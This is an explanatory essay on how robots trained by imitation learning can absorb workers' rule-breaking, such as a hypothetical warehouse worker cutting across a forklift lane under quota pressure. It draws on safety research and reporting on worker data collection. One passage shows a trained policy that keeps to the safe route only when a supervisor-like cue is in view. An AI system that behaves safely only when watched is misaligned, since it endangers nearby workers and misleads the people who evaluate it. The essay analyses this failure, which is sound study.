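# Whose intentions does a robot learn when it imitates imperfect human workers?

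## How robots learn from recorded work

In imitation learning, a robot learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it rather than from programmed instructions. This is useful because someone who packs boxes for a living can show a newcomer the job in a minute but usually could not program a robot to do it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) counts the ALVINN project of 1988 among the earliest successes. In that project, at Carnegie Mellon University, a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to turn camera images into driving actions.

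Researchers call such a recording a demonstration and the person in it the demonstrator. Much of the literature also calls that person "the expert". The term reflects an assumption of imitation learning, stated in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), that the expert's behaviour is optimal, or at least good. People at work are mostly skilled, but they also take shortcuts, break safety rules and work to their quotas, and a robot that learns from them may pick up any of this. The questions of whether it should, and whose purposes should decide, were easier to ignore when the demonstrators were researchers in a laboratory, but by 2026 many are factory workers on shift.

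### Who records the work

NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes three men handing out GoPro cameras and smart glasses at Texworth, a textile factory in Karur in southern India. One of the workers given a camera is Shoba Kirubakaran, who is 40, earns $90 a month and packs aprons in plastic. She had worn a camera twice before, but nobody had told her that the footage would train robots until the reporter, Diaa Hadid, did. Objectways, a company in the same town, gathers this kind of footage and sells it to AI developers, who call it egocentric data because the camera records roughly what the worker sees.

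Similar scenes are common in China. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("For 10 yuan an hour, she sold herself to the robots"), describes a garment factory that paid workers an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50) an hour to wear head cameras. Soon nearly everyone wore one, and many did not much care where the video went. Some employers and data firms are more open about the purpose. In Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026), vendors said the company had explained what the headbands were for, and several had heard that the robots might one day do their work.

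Rest of World reported in June 2026 that JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, wants 100,000 employees and 500,000 outsiders to make 10 million hours of recordings within two years. Data vendors in Guangdong, a province in southern China, told the magazine that they were working with dozens of electronics and packaging factories, where workers wear head cameras and wrist sensors.

In an older method, teleoperation, a person controls a robot. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset or an exoskeleton, the robot follows the operator's movements, and a computer logs what the robot sensed and did. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), which retells an earlier investigation by Rest of World, reports that China has more than 40 centres for this work, about two dozen of them fully operational. Young workers there fold clothes, stack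 blocks, and open and close microwave doors hundreds of times. The largest centre, in Beijing, covers 10,000 square metres and reproduces 16 settings at full scale, including factory work and elderly care, according to the Beijing government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025).

All this labour has so far produced modest results. Zhu Kai, who manages one training centre, says in The Standard's *Chinas embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* that a single basic skill takes thousands of sets of data. Zhu also says that fewer than 5% of the 23,000 humanoid robots China shipped in the first half of 2026 can do practical tasks on a production line, and blames a shortage of good real-world data. People who run training centres have an interest in that explanation, though it may still be right.

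Some of the recorded work is staged. Objectways has fitted out one floor as a three-bedroom house, where a woman films herself chopping onions in a fake kitchen. Elsewhere in the company, young men with cameras on their heads hold robot claws and screw bottle lids on and off about 100 times. A recording can also carry unnoticed habits that suit only the place where it was made. Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy, who works at Objectways, told NPR that many Indians eat off stainless steel plates, and that a robot that learned its grip from steel would smash the ceramic plates common in American homes. The company therefore also pays Americans to film their own housework.

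The method a company uses to collect data also affects how much ordinary misbehaviour the data contains. A camera on a factory worker's head records a real shift, including its deadlines and any corners the worker cuts. A replica kitchen can reproduce a workplace's furniture more easily than its pressures, although paid demonstrators have pressures of their own.

### A worker, a walkway and a forklift lane

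In a hypothetical warehouse, a worker can carry boxes from a packing table to a loading dock by two routes. The marked walkway takes 20 seconds. Cutting across the forklift lane takes 12 seconds, but the site's safety rules forbid it. Under an hourly quota, the worker crosses the lane on 80% of trips. A head camera records every trip, and a robot company buys the footage to train a box-carrying robot.

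Robotics describes recorded work in terms of states and actions. The *state* is everything in the situation that affects what happens next, including where the worker is standing, whether they are holding a box, and where the forklifts are and how fast they are moving. Gammelli and colleagues define it more strictly as the smallest set of variables that, together with the future control inputs, determines the system's future regardless of how it reached that point. An *action* is what the worker or the robot does in a state. Here it might be a step towards the walkway or into the lane, but a real robot arm's actions are much finer, such as motor commands sent many times a second.

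A *policy* is the rule that leads from states to actions. It can involve chance. For example, when the worker is at the packing table with a box in hand, they head for the lane on 80% of trips and the walkway on the rest. In a modern robot, the policy is usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions over one run of the task, here one trip from table to dock.

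The *reward function* is the least visible of these. It assigns numerical scores to states and actions to represent what an agent is trying to achieve. A worker's wages may well shape these scores, but they are not the scores themselves. For the box carrier, the function might add points for each delivered box, subtract some for every second of walking, and subtract either a great many or none for standing in the lane when a forklift comes. The camera records the worker's route but not the score, which has to come from another source.

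### Two routes from the recording to the robot

The direct method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. Engineers collect pairs of states and actions, choose a type of model and a measure of the gap between its predicted action and the demonstrator's, and adjust the model until the gap is small. No step involves the reason for the action. A model that predicts this worker well will mostly head for the lane, for the same statistical reason that it will pick up boxes with two hands.

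The other approach, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), treats the recording as evidence about a goal. The usual procedure is to propose a reward function, work out which policy would score best under it, compare that policy with the demonstrations, revise the reward function and repeat. The robot then acts to score well on the final reward function.

Gammelli and colleagues contrast behaviour cloning and IRL using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching someone drive. Behaviour cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular junction, which wouldn't help at a junction the driver never visited. With IRL, the robot might learn that the driver preferred roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it could apply that preference anywhere. A robot with a different body could also use the preference to choose its own route, since the best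 route for the driver may not be the best for the robot.

In the warehouse, applying an inferred goal to new situations can help or hurt. If the robot infers that the goal is to deliver boxes fast, with no penalty for crossing forklift lanes, it has a reason to cut across lanes even in buildings the worker never entered. If it instead infers that the worker dislikes crossing the lane and does so only because of the quota, it might keep to the walkway once the quota is removed. The central difficulty of the method is that several reward functions can fit the same trips.

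Today's commercial robots mostly learn by copying demonstrations directly, as far as published methods show. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes behaviour cloning from large sets of demonstrations as "the dominant paradigm" for training general-purpose robots to handle objects. The leading design is the vision-language-action model, a network that first learns from images and text on the web and then learns to output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works and finds that the default way to fit such a model to a particular robot is more supervised training, typically on demonstrations from that robot. The review leaves out systems that were announced without a description of the method, so what the more secretive companies do is partly guesswork.

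In the standard set-up that Kadam and Parsa describe, the model controlling the robot receives images from one or more cameras, an instruction in words and readings of the robot's joints, in most cases only for the present moment. It then produces a short burst of future movements; the model that Xu and colleagues build on outputs 50 actions to cover one second. None of these inputs includes an hourly quota unless somebody writes it into the instruction.

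Companies increasingly supplement demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and is scored on how well it did. Xu and colleagues used it on four fiddly tasks, such as driving screws and plugging in cables. A human supervisor marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and within a few hours of practice the success rate on a hard screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%. This is not IRL, because the score comes from the supervisor and isn't inferred from what workers did. It also wouldn't necessarily keep the robot out of the forklift lane. If the supervisor counts every delivered box as a success, both routes earn the same score, and since these methods usually value an early success above a late one, practice would tend to favour the quicker route through the lane.

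Head-camera footage of human hands contains no motor commands for a robot to copy. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the workarounds into four groups. Some methods compress the change between consecutive frames into a stand-in for an action, and some train a model to predict the coming frames. Others extract cues from the flat image, or reconstruct the scene and the motion in three dimensions. All of these recover something about movement, but none is meant to recover why the person moved that way. 易 notes that even some physical parts of the work, force and touch, are hard to reconstruct from video.

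Developers are nonetheless training robots on large amounts of recorded work. Kadam and Parsa report that the π0 model trained on about 10,000 hours of teleoperated robot data, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 on 20,000 hours of first-person human video. 易 reports more than 400,000 hours for the later GR00T 2. As the share of human video grows, robots learn more from people whose main concern during recording was their own job.

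### Whose intentions

Osa and colleagues list the questions that anyone designing an imitation system has to answer, including "Who should demonstrate?" and "What should we imitate?" They discuss the second in terms of picking out the useful features of a recording and cutting unnecessary motions. This second question is harder on a warehouse floor, because several people have a stake in how a box gets to the dock and they want different things.

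The worker wants to make the quota and presumably also to go home unhurt, and may not be trying to teach anything. Kirubakaran was packing aprons and did not know about the robots, so she cannot have meant her movements as a lesson for one. But the men screwing lids on bottles at Objectways are doing staged work, and Ramaswamy's description to NPR fits it: "We are teaching the robots what needs to be done."

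The employer set the quota and, at least on paper, enforces the rule that the quota tempts people to break. The employer's view of the lane may depend on whether anyone has been hit there lately. Employers also have an interest in the recording. Some factory owners in Guangdong worried that the equipment would slow their workers down. Carson Lin, a data supplier there, told Rest of World that he pays the owners for the data and also pitches the long-term benefit of having trained robots work in their factories one day.

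Whoever wrote the safety rule, perhaps a site safety manager or a government regulator, wanted to keep people and forklifts apart. The footage gives little sign of that purpose. It shows paint on the floor and, on most trips, a worker walking over it.

Another party is the buyer of the data, who may be several steps removed from the warehouse. A subcontractor of Objectways with 2,000 contributors supplies about a dozen larger data firms, according to an AFP report in Dawn. Further up the chain, *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a start-up that pays gig workers to film themselves and says its customers include three frontier AI labs. Such a buyer wants plenty of usable examples of physical work, has no particular view on whether workers use this lane, and may not know that it is off limits.

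The buyer also need not be the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the trained robot to work and is responsible for what it does. The deployer could be the worker's own employer or a firm on another continent with a different floor plan and more forklift traffic.

People nearby face the most risk after the worker but have the least say. The forklift driver has to brake when someone steps out with a box, and colleagues on the walkway may have to dodge whoever comes back out of the lane. They did not make the demonstration, and probably no one asked them about it. A policy trained on the footage processes the driver only as a moving shape in some frames.

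## Why workers depart from the rules

The head camera in the warehouse records that the worker crossed the forklift lane, but not why. Anyone deciding what a robot should learn from the footage needs the reason. If the safety rule is a good one, the lessons might be roughly these:

| Departure | How it might happen in the warehouse | What a robot should take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | The worker means to use the walkway but drifts over the line while chatting | Nothing |
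| Mistake | A new worker believes that forklifts don't run on Fridays | The aim of a safe trip, without the false belief |
| Routine violation | Most people on the shift cut across and nobody objects | Where the box goes, but not the route |
| Situational violation | Pallets block the walkway and the boxes still have to go out | That the walkway can be blocked, and that someone must decide what the robot does then |
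| Quota gaming | The worker sends half-empty boxes because the quota counts boxes | The purpose of the count, which is to get goods to the dock |
| Sensible adaptation | A fire on the walkway makes the lane the safer way out | The departure, together with the condition that justified it |

### Errors and violations

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes unintended errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Errors include slips (pressing the wrong button), lapses (forgetting a step) and mistakes (doing the wrong thing while believing it is right). Slips and lapses happen mostly in familiar tasks that need little concentration, so training cannot eliminate them, though better design makes them rarer. Training does help with mistakes. HSE warns that people often take a mistake for a violation when the worker never learned the safe procedure. Video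 makes that confusion easier, because a newcomer who has not heard of a rule and an experienced worker who ignores it can look the same on screen.

The psychologist James Reason became interested in violations after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, in which operators deliberately shut down safety systems to complete a test. His *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008) describes *routine violations* as habitual corner-cutting where violations are rarely punished and compliance is rarely rewarded. His example is a city park where muddy tracks across the grass show that people take shorter routes than the paths the architect laid out. The warehouse lane is a similar case, with forklifts instead of pedestrians. *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, NOPSEMA, adds that most people in a workplace commit routine violations.

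*Situational violations* start with a fault in the workplace. Under British Rail's rules, a shunter had to wait until the wagons had stopped before stepping between them to couple them. But some coupling shackles were so short that they reached only at the moment the wagons met, while the impact squeezed the buffers. To join those wagons immediately, a shunter had to be standing between them already. Shunters died every year when the buffers trapped them.

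Reason also observes that people who break a rule out of necessity often find the forbidden way easier and keep using it. A worker might first cross the lane because of the pallets on the walkway and still be crossing months after they are gone. Footage from then would show a routine violation but not how it began.

Some violations have little to do with getting the job done. Reason calls them *optimising* when they serve a personal goal such as excitement or relief from tedium, and mentions mariners who sail too close to another ship to show off their handling. Robot training can also be tedious. In an account retold by SiliconANGLE, a 20-year-old at a Chinese training centre called it a fine job but "a bit boring". *Exceptional* violations happen in circumstances the person has never faced, as when a pipeline inspector jumps into a pit full of poisonous gas to save a colleague, despite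 being trained to stay out and radio for help.

*Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* applies the same scheme to 31 violations that community pharmacy staff described. It classes 14 as routine, eight as situational, five as exceptional and four as optimising. These are counts of different violations, so they don't show how often each one happened. One routine violation was failing to accurately measure the water for mixing an antibiotic. A robot could learn that habit from video without anyone noticing, because the bottle looks full either way.

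James Reason thinks people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of breaking a rule, and that the benefits tend to be immediate while the drawbacks seem remote. The warehouse numbers fit this. Each crossing saves eight seconds, so over 100 trips the worker's 80 crossings save 10 minutes and 40 seconds, and almost none of them causes an injury.

Stricter supervision may reduce rule-breaking less than managers expect. Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform in which four factors accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking: whether people expected to break rules, whether they saw a better way to work, how competent they felt, and how well the work was planned. A rival model, based on the chance of getting caught and the resulting punishment, accounted for 20%. Combining the two raised the figure only to 67%. The study covered one platform, but the result suggests that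 rule-breaking depends more on how the employer organises the work than on how closely anyone watches it.

### How a shortcut becomes normal

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explains why whole workplaces move towards danger without anyone choosing to. Workers have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and they use it to try small variations. They soon discover which ones save effort, while managers push for the ones that save money. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the boundary of safe performance. Safety campaigns counteract them only while the campaigns continue.

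Most hazardous workplaces have several layers of protection, so breaching one of them usually has no visible effect. Rasmussen argues that this makes it hard for workers to see the boundary of safe behavior, because that boundary depends on what other people are doing. In the warehouse, crossing the lane may be survivable because the forklift drivers slow down near the packing table. If the drivers get a tighter quota and stop slowing down, the same crossing becomes more dangerous even though the worker has changed nothing.

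The 1987 *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster followed this pattern. The ferry sailed from Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized soon after leaving the harbour. Rasmussen traces the accident to people in several departments, each trying to save time or money in their own part of the operation. Reason adds that, because of the expense, managers had turned down a request for warning lights on the bridge that would have shown the doors were open.

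Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes the same process from the worker's side. Each departure that ends well becomes normal, and the next goes only slightly further. In time, workers come to see the unofficial way as a mark of skill and teach it to one another. *The Impact of Coworkers’ Safety Violations on an Individual Worker* treats the spread of violations through construction crews as social contagion. This gives a robot company less reason to trust a behavior just because many workers share it. If a hundred workers from one site all cross the lane, they may all have picked up the same local habit.

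### Work as imagined and work as done

Many safety researchers would object to treating the written rule as the standard from which workers depart, as this report has so far. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, distinguish *work as imagined*, what should happen under normal conditions, from *work as done*, what actually happens as conditions change. They argue that work mostly goes well because people adjust it, and that the same adjustments also account for the failures. They note that some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and that staff who tried to apply all of them all the time would bring the system to a halt.

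The argument is strongest for hospitals. Hollnagel and colleagues themselves say that well-engineered settings such as aviation, mining and manufacturing need few adjustments, and a warehouse with painted lanes looks closer to a factory than to an emergency department. But Dekker's main example of constant adjustment comes from aviation. Aircraft mechanics may lack the right tool or part, or have half an hour to get a plane with several faults ready for its next flight. Supervisors believe the mechanics succeed by following procedures, while the mechanics credit their skill at improvising.

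According to Reason, bad procedures accounted for nearly 70% of human performance problems in the nuclear industry. Some were wrong or out of date, and others were impossible to find or understand. In a survey of 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England, 56% of operators and 51% of managers used "black books", private notes on how to do the job. Use of the official procedures ranged from 80% for jobs critical to safety or quality to 10% for maintenance. One reason workers gave for ignoring the procedures was that the job would not get done otherwise.

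Following a procedure can sometimes be fatal. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, emergency instructions required the crew to go to the galley area, which lay in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who obeyed died. A group of divers ignored the instructions, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and survived. Their choice was what Reason calls a correct violation. Dekker adds that adapting can fail too, and that people usually have to choose between following a procedure and adapting it without knowing which will be the mistake.

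Work-to-rule strikes, in which workers protest by following every rule exactly, show how much employers rely on workers departing from them. Reason recalls that British train crews once took all the breaks they were due but did not regularly claim, and by the end of the day trains were late and scattered around the country. Rasmussen concludes that people practically never follow rules and instructions to the letter, and Dekker concludes that it can be impossible to both obey the rules and finish the work.

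The strikes show less about whether any particular rule is a good one. The rail crews disrupted the timetable by resting, which shows that it depended on crews giving up their breaks, and hardly that rest breaks are a bad idea. A work-to-rule in the warehouse would put everyone on the walkway, raising the average trip from the present 13.6 seconds to 20. If the dock then fell behind, the employer would learn that the quota depended on workers using the forbidden route. That could be a reason to move the walkway, lower the quota or hire someone, but the lane would be as dangerous as before.

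### What happens under pressure

Nurses who give medicines with a barcode system are supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the package, so that a computer can check both against the prescription. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) sent trained observers to follow 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. In 62.7% of 5,793 administrations, the nurse departed from the procedure at least once. Often the nurse did not scan at all. In other cases the patient had no barcode wristband, so the nurse could not have followed the procedure as written.

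The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer, and 3.6 times as high on the evening round as on the early morning one. The nurses' experience made no significant difference, so carelessness among beginners seems an unlikely explanation. The study is observational and cannot prove that workload caused the workarounds. An earlier analysis of the same observations linked workarounds to medication errors, so not all of them were harmless improvements on a clumsy system.

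*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report on Amazon by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, is the most detailed public account of pace and safety in warehouses, but it is disputed. The staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon requires workers to use step stools for high shelves and to lift anything between 50 and 100 pounds with a partner. Workers told the committee that they regularly skipped both to meet their hourly rates, and that a colleague who stopped to help with a lift could lose credit for the time.

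Some workers also described rushed training on forklifts and similar vehicles, with as little as 10 or 15 minutes of practice each. One worker in Pennsylvania said accidents happened nearly every day. If that is typical, a person on foot who expects the driver to brake is depending on someone who is also in a hurry.

The committee also obtained details of Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that began in 2020. During the pandemic, Amazon had paused discipline for missing speed requirements and given workers more time off. The Soteria team found lower injury risk under both policies and asked to make them permanent. Senior leaders declined, citing productivity and on-time delivery.

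Amazon rejected the report as selective and outdated. It said that between 2019 and 2023 its deliveries got faster while its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% and its rate of injuries causing lost work time by 75%. It called the Soteria analysis flawed and cited a Washington state judge's finding that the state's labour department had not shown Amazon's pace of work to be hazardous, a ruling that stood after an appeal. It also objected that the committee had interviewed only 135 workers, less than 0.02% of its US workforce.

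Amazon is right that the interviews cannot show how many workers skip the step stool, but they are better evidence of how it happens. The falling injury rate doesn't rule out that a faster pace raises the risk at a given workstation, because new equipment and shorter routes could still reduce injuries across the company. Amazon's statement that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is accomplishing that week matters more for robot training. If some of the team reach their numbers by lifting alone, the expectation already includes the shortcut, and someone who follows the rule will look slow.

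### Working to the measure

The box carrier who crosses the lane still delivers the boxes, whereas a worker who games a quota raises the count without serving its purpose. Dekker notes that employers can easily measure goals such as punctuality, but it is much harder to measure how much safety a worker has sacrificed to meet them.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out the general logic in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some better than others. If effort on one task makes it harder to put effort into the others, higher pay for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. An employer who cares about both may do better to pay a flat wage. In the warehouse, the measured task is delivering boxes, and the unmeasured ones include packing them properly and watching for forklifts.

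Piece rates can also slow people down. In 1944 and 1945, the sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in an American machine shop where pay depended on output above a guaranteed hourly wage. On well-paid jobs, the machinists limited their output to a level they thought was safe, because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned more. On badly paid jobs, where even hard work would barely beat the guaranteed wage, they dawdled. A head camera on one of these machinists would have recorded slow work that looked careful. A robot trained on the recording might learn the pace along with the drilling, even though the machinists were slow because of the pay rates.

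### Working for the camera

Recording workers gives them additional incentives, even when the task is staged. In a Los Angeles Times report, Naveen Kumar, who works for Objectways in India, has to take each towel from a basket with only his right hand, shake it out with both hands, fold it three times and put it in the left corner of the desk. If he takes more than a minute or misses a step, he starts again. In The Denver Gazette's copy of the story, Kumar says the team sometimes has to delete 150 or 200 videos because of small errors in folding or placing the towels.

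These checks probably remove a lot of slips. They also put some time pressure on workers, since someone who folds carefully but takes 70 seconds fails. Reviewers can only reject what they have been told to look for. Someone checking warehouse clips for visible hands and a delivered box would have no reason to reject a clip of a worker cutting across the forklift lane, and a time limit would, if anything, favour that shortcut.

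Software can do some of the checking during the recording. In AFP's *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), a woman named Sriramyachandra describes an app that blares "hands not detected" when she isn't filming properly. Keeping the hands in view is a sensible requirement for someone making coffee, but a person carrying boxes near forklifts might respond to the alert by looking down at their hands when they ought to be looking around. The robot would then learn from someone who was looking in the wrong place.

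How the company pays also matters. *Tesla is hiring workers for $48 an hour to wear motion-capture suits* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes job listings that offered data collectors $25.25 to $48 an hour and required them to be able to walk for more than seven hours a day. Hourly pay gives them no direct reason to rush, though some of their movements may show fatigue after seven hours of walking in a motion-capture suit. A company that paid per accepted clip would reward people for choosing easy versions of the task and repeating whatever the reviewer passed last time. Large collection targets could have a similar effect on the company itself. For instance, an hour of the same easy task counts as much as any other hour toward JD.com's goal of 10 million hours of footage.

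People may also behave better when they know they are being filmed. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that many factory workers wearing body cameras fear surveillance. A box carrier who suspects that the employer will see the video might use the walkway more on camera, in which case the 80% in the footage would understate the usual rate. The effect seems to have limits, since the Dutch nurses worked around the system most of the time even though they knew someone was watching them. However, they did not know what the observer was recording, and nobody knows what they did when they were alone.

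News reports can show that these pressures exist, but not how much they change the data. Measuring the effect would require a comparison, such as using a floor sensor to count lane crossings on shifts with and without head cameras, or giving the same task to people paid by the hour and people paid by the clip.

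## What a robot copies when it imitates actions directly

Suppose the company that bought the warehouse footage reconstructs the movements in it and trains its robot by behaviour cloning. The robot's policy gives each possible action a probability in each state, and training adjusts those probabilities until the recorded actions come out as likely as possible. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

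(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where N is the number of recorded moments, sᵢ is the state at one of those moments, aᵢ is what the worker did in it, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. Because of the logarithm, a policy scores very badly if it gives a tiny probability to something the worker actually did. The formula has no term for whether the action was safe or allowed.

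For the packing table, the formula can be solved by hand. In 100 trips, the worker heads for the forklift lane 80 times and for the walkway 20 times. If the policy chooses the lane with probability q, these trips contribute 80 log q + 20 log(1 − q) to the sum. This expression is highest where its slope, 80/q − 20/(1 − q), is zero, which happens at q = 0.8. The best possible copy of this worker therefore chooses the lane 80% of the time, and more footage of the same habit would only make that estimate more precise.

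### From a probability to a route

The robot still has to use the 80% to choose a route. It can pick an action at random, weighted by each action's probability. It then crosses the lane on about 80 trips out of 100, as the worker did.

The robot can instead always take the most likely action, which makes its behaviour steadier. But the lane is the most likely choice at the start of every trip, so the robot then crosses 100 times out of 100. Engineers can also sharpen the probabilities before drawing from them. For instance, squaring both and rescaling them to add up to one turns 80% into 94%. So a robot can break a rule more often than the person it learned from, even if training has worked perfectly.

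Simpler policies output one predicted movement instead of probabilities, and training minimises the squared distance between that movement and the recorded one. The best prediction is then an average of the recorded movements. If the walkway route is 0 and the lane route is 1, the prediction p that minimises 80(1 − p)² + 20p² is 0.8, so the robot steers for a point four-fifths of the way from the walkway to the lane crossing, where the worker never went. If a storage rack stands there, the robot drives into it. Otherwise, it ends up somewhere for which the recordings contain no example of what to do next.

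Researchers have largely solved this problem. A policy can output several bell curves, one centred on each route, or it can generate a short sequence of movements from random noise, as many current robot models do. Either way, the robot commits to one route and avoids the rack. It still crosses the lane with whatever probability the policy assigns to doing so.

### Rare compliance and accidental triggers

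The 20 walkway trips may be the most useful part of the recording, because the worker may have had a reason for them. If a forklift was reversing towards the crossing on two of those trips, the robot ought to learn to stay out of the lane whenever a forklift reverses. Behaviour cloning can learn this in principle, since the forklift is part of the state, but doing so barely improves the policy's score. If the policy gives the lane a probability of 80% on every trip, the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the worker's 100 choices add up to about 50. Learning the forklift exception lowers that total only to about 47.

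The gain is even smaller in a real robot. Xu and colleagues built on a model that outputs 50 actions a second, so a 12-second crossing contains 600 actions and a 20-second walk contains 1,000. Only a few of these, near the packing table, decide the route. A policy could get an excellent overall score by predicting nearly all the others well and still ignore the reversing forklift.

Other cues are common enough for the policy to learn easily, including some that it shouldn't act on. Suppose a supervisor is in view on 20 of the 100 trips, and the worker takes the walkway on those trips and crosses the lane on the other 80. The overall crossing rate is still 80%, but a policy can now predict every trip by checking for the supervisor, and training pushes it to do so. The supervisor's absence becomes a trigger for crossing the lane, although nobody intended it.

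In ordinary use this trigger would be present most of the time, since companies often buy robots so that they need fewer people on the floor. Exceptions would include days when the deployer's engineers come to watch. The engineers might not have to resemble the supervisor, because the network may have learned to respond to something as crude as a stationary high-visibility vest. The robot would behave safely in front of them because of a correlation it learned from the footage, not because it was hiding anything.

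De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described a related problem in 2019, which they called *causal confusion*. In their hypothetical example, a driving policy's input includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on and gives too little weight to the road. That light is only an effect of braking, whereas the supervisor really is why the worker takes the walkway. The robot's policy has therefore learned something true about the worker, but the supervisor is a poor reason for a robot to keep out of a forklift's way.

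### What clumsy demonstrators do to a robot

Experiments on imperfect demonstrations have mostly studied clumsiness, which is easier to produce in a laboratory than rule-breaking. For years researchers produced it by training a simulated expert and inserting random actions into its behaviour.

In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues released robomimic, a collection that included recordings from six operators of varying skill. *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations* (Sojib and Begum, 2024) describes these recordings as flawed mainly because they are inefficient. The operators took roundabout paths but finished the task. Standard behaviour cloning did worse on such data, but BC-RNN, a version with a memory of earlier moments, learned a more robust policy from it, mainly because the detours had taken the operators through more situations. Imperfect demonstrations can therefore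 help, for example by showing a robot how to recover after it has missed the object.

Sojib and Begum wanted a wider range of errors. They recruited 15 people with no robotics experience, who controlled a robot arm by tilting a phone and moving a slider on its screen. Their dataset has 1,200 demonstrations of five tasks, three in simulation and two on a real robot. Some participants struggled with the controls but eventually completed the task, and others failed. For comparison, Sojib acted as the expert, recording efficient demonstrations and deliberate failures, such as picking up a spoon neatly and then throwing it on the table.

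Sojib and Begum measured the damage from faulty demonstrations by training BC-RNN on expert demonstrations alone and then on sets in which faulty demonstrations replaced 20% of the expert ones. The table gives success rates when the faulty demonstrations were accidental failures. The last column gives the rates after a filter removed the demonstrations that looked wrong.

| Task | Expert demonstrations only | 20% accidental failures | Same set after filtering |
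|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block (simulated) | 99% | 71% | 90% |
| Move a can to a bin (simulated) | 69% | 59% | 67% |
| Put a square nut on a peg (simulated) | 57% | 23% | 52% |
| Close a drawer (real robot) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Put a spoon in a cup (real robot) | 100% | 20% | 100% |

Scores fell sharply on the real robot, but they are all multiples of 10%, which suggests few trials. The simulated results are more reliable. Clumsy demonstrations that eventually succeeded did about as much harm as failed ones, cutting the score to 25% on the nut task and 73% on the block task. A company that keeps every recording in which the box reaches the dock would therefore keep clumsy demonstrations that could considerably worsen the robot's performance, even if no worker broke a rule.

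Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, looked more closely at what untrained people do. They asked 40 passers-by in a university atrium to use an Xbox controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar and pour a topping onto ice cream. Each person could practise for up to three minutes and then had one attempt. Two robotics experts replayed the recordings in simulation and marked every stretch that was not a direct route to the goal, and a third expert checked their work.

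Of the 40 people, 33 succeeded, but the average participant went off course about 14 times in a task that took about 84 seconds. These episodes filled 48% of the recorded time. Fang and colleagues sorted them into exploration, mistakes, pauses and back-and-forth alignment. The episodes followed patterns. Nearly three-quarters of the alignment movements began and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the cup, and more than half of all the episodes came near the change from one stage of the task to the next. The controller also affected how people moved the arm, which was along a single dimension 75% of the time.

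Systematic errors don't cancel out in a large dataset the way random ones tend to. If most operators pause before closing the gripper, pausing is the most likely action at that point. A robot that acts only on what it currently observes might then get stuck, because the scene looks the same after a pause as it did before.

Fang and colleagues studied one task and did not train a robot on the recordings, so their figures describe the people and are not direct evidence about a policy. Their participants were also beginners using an awkward tool. The box carrier has been walking for decades and crosses the lane fluently, so that error looks much more like skill.

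### Filtering by agreement

The obvious remedy for bad demonstrations is to leave them out or count them for less. This is easy in behaviour cloning. Engineers multiply each term of the sum by a weight f(sᵢ, aᵢ), so that training maximises the total of f(sᵢ, aᵢ) log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). A weight of zero deletes a recorded moment and a weight of two counts it twice. Choosing the weights is harder. People can label or rank the demonstrations, and a robot can also learn a reward function from rankings, but labelling and ranking take a lot of work, so many researchers have looked for weights that a computer can calculate from the recordings.

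The filter used for the last column of the table gives each whole demonstration a weight between zero and one. The developer first guesses what share of the demonstrations is correct. The computer then trains a policy and adjusts the weights at the same time. Because the weights must add up to the guessed share, the computer does best by lowering the weights of the demonstrations that the policy predicts worst. A further term penalises demonstrations whose overall path is unusual. Finally, the computer rounds each weight to zero or one and discards the demonstrations weighted zero.

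Sojib and Begum state that the filter assumes correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones and agree with each other more than the incorrect ones do. Both assumptions are plausible for someone teaching a robot at home, because people tend to fumble in different ways. The filter also worked when 60 of 150 demonstrations were failures. A version that needed no guess about the share of correct demonstrations rejected all 60 failures and wrongly discarded three good demonstrations.

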